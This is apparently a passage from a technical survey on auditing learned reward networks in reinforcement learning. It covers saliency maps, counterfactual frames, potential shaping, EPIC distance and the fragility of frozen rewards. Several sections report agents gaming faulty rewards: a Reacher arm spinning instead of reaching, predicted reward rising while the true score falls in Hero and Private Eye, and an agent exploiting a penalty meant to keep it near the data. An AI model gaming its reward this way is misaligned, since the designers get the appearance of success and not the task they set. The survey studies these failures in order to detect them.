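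In a feeding task from Tien and colleagues, a robot should bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The reward network received lists of numbers, not images. Let d be the spoon's position minus the mouth's position along one axis. A sensible reward would be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the learned reward behaved more like −d, because most of the recorded approaches came from in front of the face, where d is positive and the two rules agree. Both rules have a derivative of −1 with respect to d there, so a gradient map would highlight the right feature and look the same for the good reward and the bad one. Behind the head, at d = −5, the sensible rule gives −5 and the learned one gives +5, so running the network once with the spoon there would reveal the fault.

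Research on language models also suggests caution about treating a component's contribution as its causal effect. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, ranked 64 internal components of two reward models by their linear contribution to the score and by the effect of replacing their activity. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. Each average covers only three pairs of answers, and the components are layers of the network, not parts of its input, so the result is only indirectly relevant to saliency maps of game frames.

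Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security, because the methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to. It is therefore worth testing a few hypotheses that no map suggested, such as one about the absent aliens in Space Invaders. Good features to test are displays that change when the agent scores, objects that disappear when it succeeds, and quantities that stay on one side of their target throughout the training data.

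### Comparing courses of action instead of pixels

Wehner and colleagues explain a reward network by comparing stretches of behaviour instead of using a map. They take a short stretch of an agent's recorded behaviour, return to the state where it began, and choose different actions from there. They then show both stretches with the average reward that the network gives each one. In their illustration, a car receives +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving, so a reader might guess that the network penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. Both stretches come from running the environment, so every frame can really occur.

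A recording allows too many alternatives to show them all, so an algorithm searches for the most useful pairs. It scores each pair on six criteria, including how much the rewards differ, how similar the stretches are otherwise, and how short they are. The better of the two search methods adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of actions by random simulation. It took about 15 seconds per pair, and its stretches averaged fewer than three steps.

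They tested the method in a grid world representing a burning building, where a player rescues seven people and reduces the fire. The reward network had learned from 1,000 recordings of an expert policy. In place of a human reader, they trained a small neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 handwritten features such as the average distance from an object. They measured how well this small network predicted the rewards of unseen stretches.

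The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so they explained at most 36% of the variation. Pairs built from random actions gave much lower correlations, so the search found more informative examples. Part of the shortfall may come from the handwritten features leaving out something the reward network used. The reward was also noisy and often differed between situations that looked alike, which would make it hard for any reader to learn.

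These results concern one reward function in one environment, and no people took part. A person would see far fewer than 800 pairs and could not keep track of 46 features, but would have an understanding of the task that the small network lacked. So 0.60 could overestimate or underestimate what a person would learn.

Testing only possible frames can also hide differences between the true reward rule and the learned one. In CoinFlipGoal, no sequence of actions can remove the goal block from view without covering it, or add a second block. The two rules therefore agree on everything the agent can do, and comparing real courses of action would never reveal the difference. Michaud and colleagues revealed it with handmade transitions showing situations that the environment doesn't allow. An auditor who expects the environment to change after deployment needs such inputs, while comparing real courses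 of action is better for finding out what the network rewards in the environment as it is.

### Reward models for robots

Hardly any published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply saliency maps to image-based reward models in robot control. Researchers do apply them to robot policies. For example, *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares ways of summarising camera images inside a policy, using saliency maps to show which image regions influence the predicted action. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) studies an image-based reward model, but evaluates it by comparing its predicted rewards with handwritten ones and by training policies on the predicted rewards.

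*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest equivalent to the altered inputs above. It studied Robometer, a reward model that receives eight camera frames and an instruction and returns a probability of success. In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it sometimes opened the upper drawer instead. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, hardly better than chance.

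The problem is hard to see in the overall figure of 85% because that figure averages both kinds of failure by how common they are, and most failures achieve very little and are easy to recognise. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of its attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, so wrong drawers made up about 17% of the failures. For the average to be 85%, Robometer must have ranked successes above the other failures about 91% of the time. An auditor who maps randomly chosen failures would therefore mostly see the easy kind, and should deliberately include some near misses.

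Luo and colleagues re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction kept in its starting position, then scored the attempt again. In the new frames of a wrong-drawer attempt, the upper drawer never moves, so the score should fall if that movement had earned the high score. Policies trained on the re-rendered reward did not show the marked increase in wrong-drawer failures that the original reward had caused.

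As a counterfactual test should, this one changes one thing for a stated reason. The reason came from the instruction, so no map was needed, but the test does require a simulator or another way to re-render the scene. Saliency maps of a wrong-drawer attempt and a correct attempt would probably both be bright on the moving drawer, and neither would show whether the model's output depended on which drawer the instruction named.

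## Judging whether the finding matters for the trained agent

Even if altering frames confirms that a reward network responds to the height of the ball, this does not show whether an agent trained on that network will play differently because of it. A saliency map reflects every change in the network's output, but the best policy depends only on how the total rewards of different courses of action compare. Michaud and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason their maps could not predict how a policy would behave.

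### Changes to a reward, worked by hand

Let h be the ball's height in s and h' its height in s'. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward one step later counts for 1% less. The table shows how five changes to a reward affect its gradient map and the best policy.

| Change to the reward | Gradient map | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 10 | Ten times stronger | Same |
| Add 0.99 × 5h' − 5h | Adds 4.95 for h' and −5 for h | Same |
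| Add 5h' | Adds 5 for h' | Can change, since a high ball now pays at every step |
| Add 0.1 to every step | Same | Can change if the agent can end the episode |
| Swap the best state (1.00) and the second-best (0.99) | Changes by about 1% | Changes |

Multiplying a learned reward by 10 multiplies every policy's total reward by 10, so the policies keep the same ranking, but a blur map becomes a hundred times stronger because it squares the difference. In practice, reward scale can still affect how well an agent learns. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to reward scale, and reports rescaling the learned rewards every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05.

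The second row is potential shaping with Φ = 5h. When the discounted terms are added up over an episode of T steps, each potential cancels against the next, leaving

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state counts as zero, the discounted sum of the added rewards is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent cannot change that. For example, suppose the ball's height is 2, 3 and 1 before the episode ends. The potentials are 10, 15 and 5, the added rewards are 4.85, −10.05 and −5, and their discounted sum is 4.85 − 9.95 − 4.90 = −10. Any other episode from the same start also gains −10. The saliency map is now bright on the ball, even though the added rewards give the agent no reason to act differently.

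Adding 5h' alone gives almost the same gradient in s', 5 instead of 4.95, but the gradient in s is 0 instead of −5. A researcher therefore needs signed maps of both observations to distinguish a harmless dependence on the ball from one that rewards the agent for keeping it in the air. An Atari network of the form R(s') can also contain shaping, because its four stacked frames include the newest frame of the previous step. The gradients for height are then 4.95 in the newest frame and −5 in the one before, but this pattern disappears if the researcher combines the frames into one map.

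People who compare clips tend to reward progress as well as results, and their preferences need not follow the shaping formula. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained on human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong than agents trained on labels computed from the game score. They attributed this partly to labellers' attempts at shaping, which produced misaligned reward networks.

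The fourth change adds a constant to the reward, and a constant has no gradient, so it doesn't appear on any gradient map. It can still change which policy is best. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. With an extra 0.1 per step, an agent that reaches the goal in one step gets 1.1, while one that never reaches it collects 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, so staying away becomes the better policy. The zero point of a preference-trained network is arbitrary, so its reward could easily include such a constant. Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the ends of episodes from their Atari agents, which turned each game into one continuous episode.

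In the last row, an agent that can visit only one of the two states switches to the other after the swap. How much reward it loses depends on the states' true rewards. If they are truly worth 1.00 and 0.99, it loses 1%. If the second is truly worth −1 but the network rates it almost as high as the best, the agent's choice depends on a difference too small to see on a map.

### Removing the harmless part before making a map

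Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose to strip out shaping before anyone looks at a reward. They train a second network to find the potential Φ that makes

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

as simple as possible, and then display r' in place of r. "Simple" means either that the average of |r'| is small, so that most rewards are near zero, or that the reward changes little from one step to the next. In the example above, the right potential is Φ = −5h, which turns the added rewards of 4.85, −10.05 and −5 back into zeros.

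Jenner and Gleave tested their method of simplifying rewards on 10 × 10 grid worlds, where they could plot every possible transition. When they disguised a reward for reaching one square by adding shaping based on the distance to it, the method recovered something close to the original. It also worked with random shaping. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations stayed noisy after simplification. In mountain car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the simplified rewards were clearer but still noisy. Because shaped copies of the true reward had mostly come out clean, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects errors in the learned reward.

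Those errors may still not matter to the agent, because shaping isn't the only change to a reward that can leave the best policy the same. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for those states have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. A map of the first reward would highlight whatever distinguishes the two states, while a map of the second would not. The best policy is the same for both, but only while the probabilities stay equal. Jenner and Gleave exclude such changes because they want the simplified reward to remain equivalent in any environment.

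Nobody seems to have used Jenner and Gleave's preprocessing method to make saliency maps. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* suggests that choosing Φ to make the gradients sparse, instead of the rewards, might improve such maps, but does not test this. It also warns that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so an agent trained on r may behave differently from one trained on r'. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists the method, with judging the trained policy's behaviour as the alternative.

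Michaud and colleagues suggest starting from EPIC, a distance between two reward functions. EPIC removes the effect of shaping, rescales both rewards to a common size and measures their average difference over a chosen set of transitions. It therefore ignores differences that wouldn't change an agent's behavior, but it requires the true reward for comparison, which is unavailable whenever reward learning is needed.

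### Agents trained on the mapped networks

Michaud and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents on the reward networks they had examined with saliency maps. The grid-world network had learned to respond to visible goal blocks, and its output was badly wrong in TwoGoals, the version with a second block. But an agent trained on that network in TwoGoals earned almost exactly the same true return as one trained on the true reward.

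The network's outputs there, about 0 at a block and slightly less elsewhere, suggest why. If "slightly less" was −0.2, the learned reward was 0.2 times the true reward minus 0.2, a change of scale plus a constant. The constant penalises delay, which pushes the agent towards a block, where it should go anyway. Michaud and colleagues describe such rewards as getting lucky. They imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The same network would reward the agent for touching it, but the agent would earn nothing under the true rule.

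Each Atari agent trained for 10 million steps, with the score display either on the screen or removed. The reward networks had all learned with the display visible.

| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
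| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Breakout reward network's saliency map sensibly highlighted the ball, while the Seaquest network's highlighted the score display. Yet in relative terms, the agent trained with the Seaquest network did about as well as the Breakout agent when the score display was shown, and much better when it was removed.

The Seaquest lead comes partly from dividing one agent's return by the other's. Removing the display cut the return of the agent trained on the true reward by 47%, and that of the agent trained on the learned reward by 24%. The network's dependence on the display may therefore have harmed the second agent in a way the ratio doesn't show. The shares also don't subtract what random play would earn, which differs between games.

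A bigger problem is that Michaud and colleagues give one number per cell, with no count of training runs and no error bars. The confidence intervals on their grid-world curves cover only the choice of evaluation episodes, not differences between training runs. In Breakout, the agent trained on the true reward did 28% worse without the display, although its reward was the same. Either that agent was using the display or two runs can differ by that much, in which case a gap between 35% and 58% could be chance. The table shows that a plausible map does not guarantee a good agent, but it is not enough to rank the two networks.

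It is also unclear why the Breakout agent reached only 39% even though the reward network returned 0 and 1 at the right times. One plausible reason is that the network learned from an expert's play, while a new agent starts out playing badly and sees frames the expert seldom produced. Michaud and colleagues didn't test this, but other researchers have studied the problem directly.

### Rewards that fail when a new agent trains on them

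Michaud and colleagues call saliency maps conservative because they flag the important changes along with many irrelevant ones. That description fits changes a researcher makes to the environment, but it doesn't cover an agent that seeks out frames unlike any in the training data.

The closest evidence for image-based networks comes from Ibarz and colleagues. They trained reward networks for nine Atari games from demonstrations and preferences, with the score display blacked out. The agent and the network learned together, so labellers could correct the network as the agent changed. They then froze the network from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training, the predicted reward rose dramatically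 while the true score fell. The researchers show these curves for only one run per game.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran the same test with more repetitions. They call the agent that learns alongside the reward network the sampler and the new agent the relearner. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they trained ten reward networks at each setting and five relearners on each network. Training the sampler for longer, up to 8 million steps, improved it but made the relearners worse. They attribute this to a skilled sampler supplying mostly clips of good running, so that the network learns little about the clumsy movement every new agent starts with.

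The failure is directly visible in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns its reward by staying in one of them. The samplers rarely entered the other room, and single networks sometimes gave cells there a higher reward than any cell in the rewarded room. Some relearners then earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks removed the problem in 20 runs. For example, if the best true cell is worth 10 and one network wrongly gives an unvisited cell 15 while the other four give it 0, the average is 3 and the cell no longer attracts the agent.

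All these inputs were short lists of numbers. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks are simple and that the Atari failures may have a different cause. In a smaller grid world, training the sampler for longer did not harm the relearners, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew after 400,000 steps.

Frames from a finished agent's play come from the region where the reward network works best. Given these results, the sample of frames to map should also include a new agent's early frames, such as those from random play.

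### What Tien and colleagues saw when they inspected their rewards

Tien and colleagues found several failures, including the one in Reacher, where an arm learned to spin instead of reaching its target. For each task, they compared the agent trained on the learned reward with a good agent trained on the true reward, averaging over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Learned reward: own agent / good agent | Success: own agent / good agent |
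|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 99.7% | 190.6 / 816.0 | 33% / 86% |

The third column shows whether the reward or the training was at fault. In the first two tasks, the learned reward ranks the bad agent above the good one, so better training would have made the agent's behavior worse. In HalfCheetah, it ranks the good agent far higher, so the reward was sound on this point and the agent had failed to learn from it.

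To find out what had gone wrong, they made gradient maps for every time step of an episode, together with maps of how widely each input varied during it. Each row is a named quantity, such as a joint's speed, so no one has to interpret a patch of pixels. In Reacher, the spinning arm reached enormous speeds, but the gradient for one joint's speed was only slightly positive, so the gradient map alone would have made the speed look unimportant. An input with a small gradient can still affect the reward more than one with a large gradient if it varies much more widely. For instance, a gradient of 0.1 over a range of 100 adds 10 to the reward, while a gradient of 2 over a range of 0.3 adds 0.6.

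In the feeding task, the gradient for the distance between spoon and mouth kept the same sign even when the spoon was behind the patient's head, where the gradient of a sound reward would have changed sign. In the scratching task, two joints of the arm had large positive gradients, although moving them had no such value under the true reward.

These maps explained the failures well, but Tien and colleagues made them from an episode played by the agent that had already learned the bad behaviour. Before training, nobody would have had an episode with a spinning arm, and the inputs would have varied over their ordinary ranges. The maps are therefore good evidence for diagnosing the failures afterwards, but they provide little evidence about whether a researcher could have predicted them. The range map also has no direct equivalent for images, since a pixel can't go beyond black or white. With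 images, an agent leaves the training data by producing unfamiliar arrangements of ordinary pixels.

Tien and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the reward network's training data from the agent's experience, and used its outputs to estimate the distance between them. The estimates didn't always follow performance. Removing irrelevant inputs reduced the distance from 18.7 to 8.6 in the scratching task but increased it from 4.7 to 7.0 in the feeding task. Penalising the agent for moving away from the data made performance worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well.

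The ranking of two reward networks by EPIC distance reversed depending on which states were used to compute it. On the feeding task's training data, a network trained with noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained with perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that agents visited during training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). A saliency map also depends on the frames chosen for it.

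### Separating a harmless cue from a dangerous one

A spurious cue matters mainly if the agent can produce it without earning the true reward. In Seaquest, the displayed score changes only when the player earns points, so a network that detects the change outputs the correct reward as long as the score is displayed.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a case where the agent can separate a misleading cue from the goal. An agent walks to a goal in a grid world while carrying a glass of water, which ripples whenever the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. But the agent can also get still water by stopping anywhere else. With ordinary preference learning, agents earned 12.9 on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2.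 A method that chose more informative comparisons earned 18.1, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Chen and colleagues found that the results depended mainly on how many runs picked up the wrong cue. Networks trained by the same procedure can differ on this, so the saliency map needs to come from the network that will train the agent.

A researcher can also test the effect on behaviour without training anything, by adding up the discounted learned reward of recorded episodes that begin from the same state and checking whether the totals rank the episodes as people would want. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding potential-based shaping changes neither this order nor which policies are optimal. For example, if two episodes total 12 and 9, multiplying the reward by 10 makes the totals 120 and 90, and shaping with Φ(s₀) = 10 makes them 2 and −1. The researcher can then remove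 the suspect cue from every frame and add up the rewards again. If the order stays the same, the cue does not determine how those episodes rank, even if it is bright on the saliency map.

The test covers only the episodes in the recording. The Reacher network did well on unseen pairs and still failed, because those pairs contained no fast spinning. The recordings should therefore include bad and unusual play, such as standing still, moving at full speed or running past the target. A saliency map can suggest some of these behaviours by showing which features the reward responds to.

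For behaviour that nobody recorded, the only test is to train several new agents from scratch on the frozen reward network and watch what they do. This takes millions of steps per agent, which inspecting the network was meant to avoid. If the predicted reward keeps rising while people judge the play to be getting worse, as in Hero and Private Eye, the agent is exploiting a fault in the reward.
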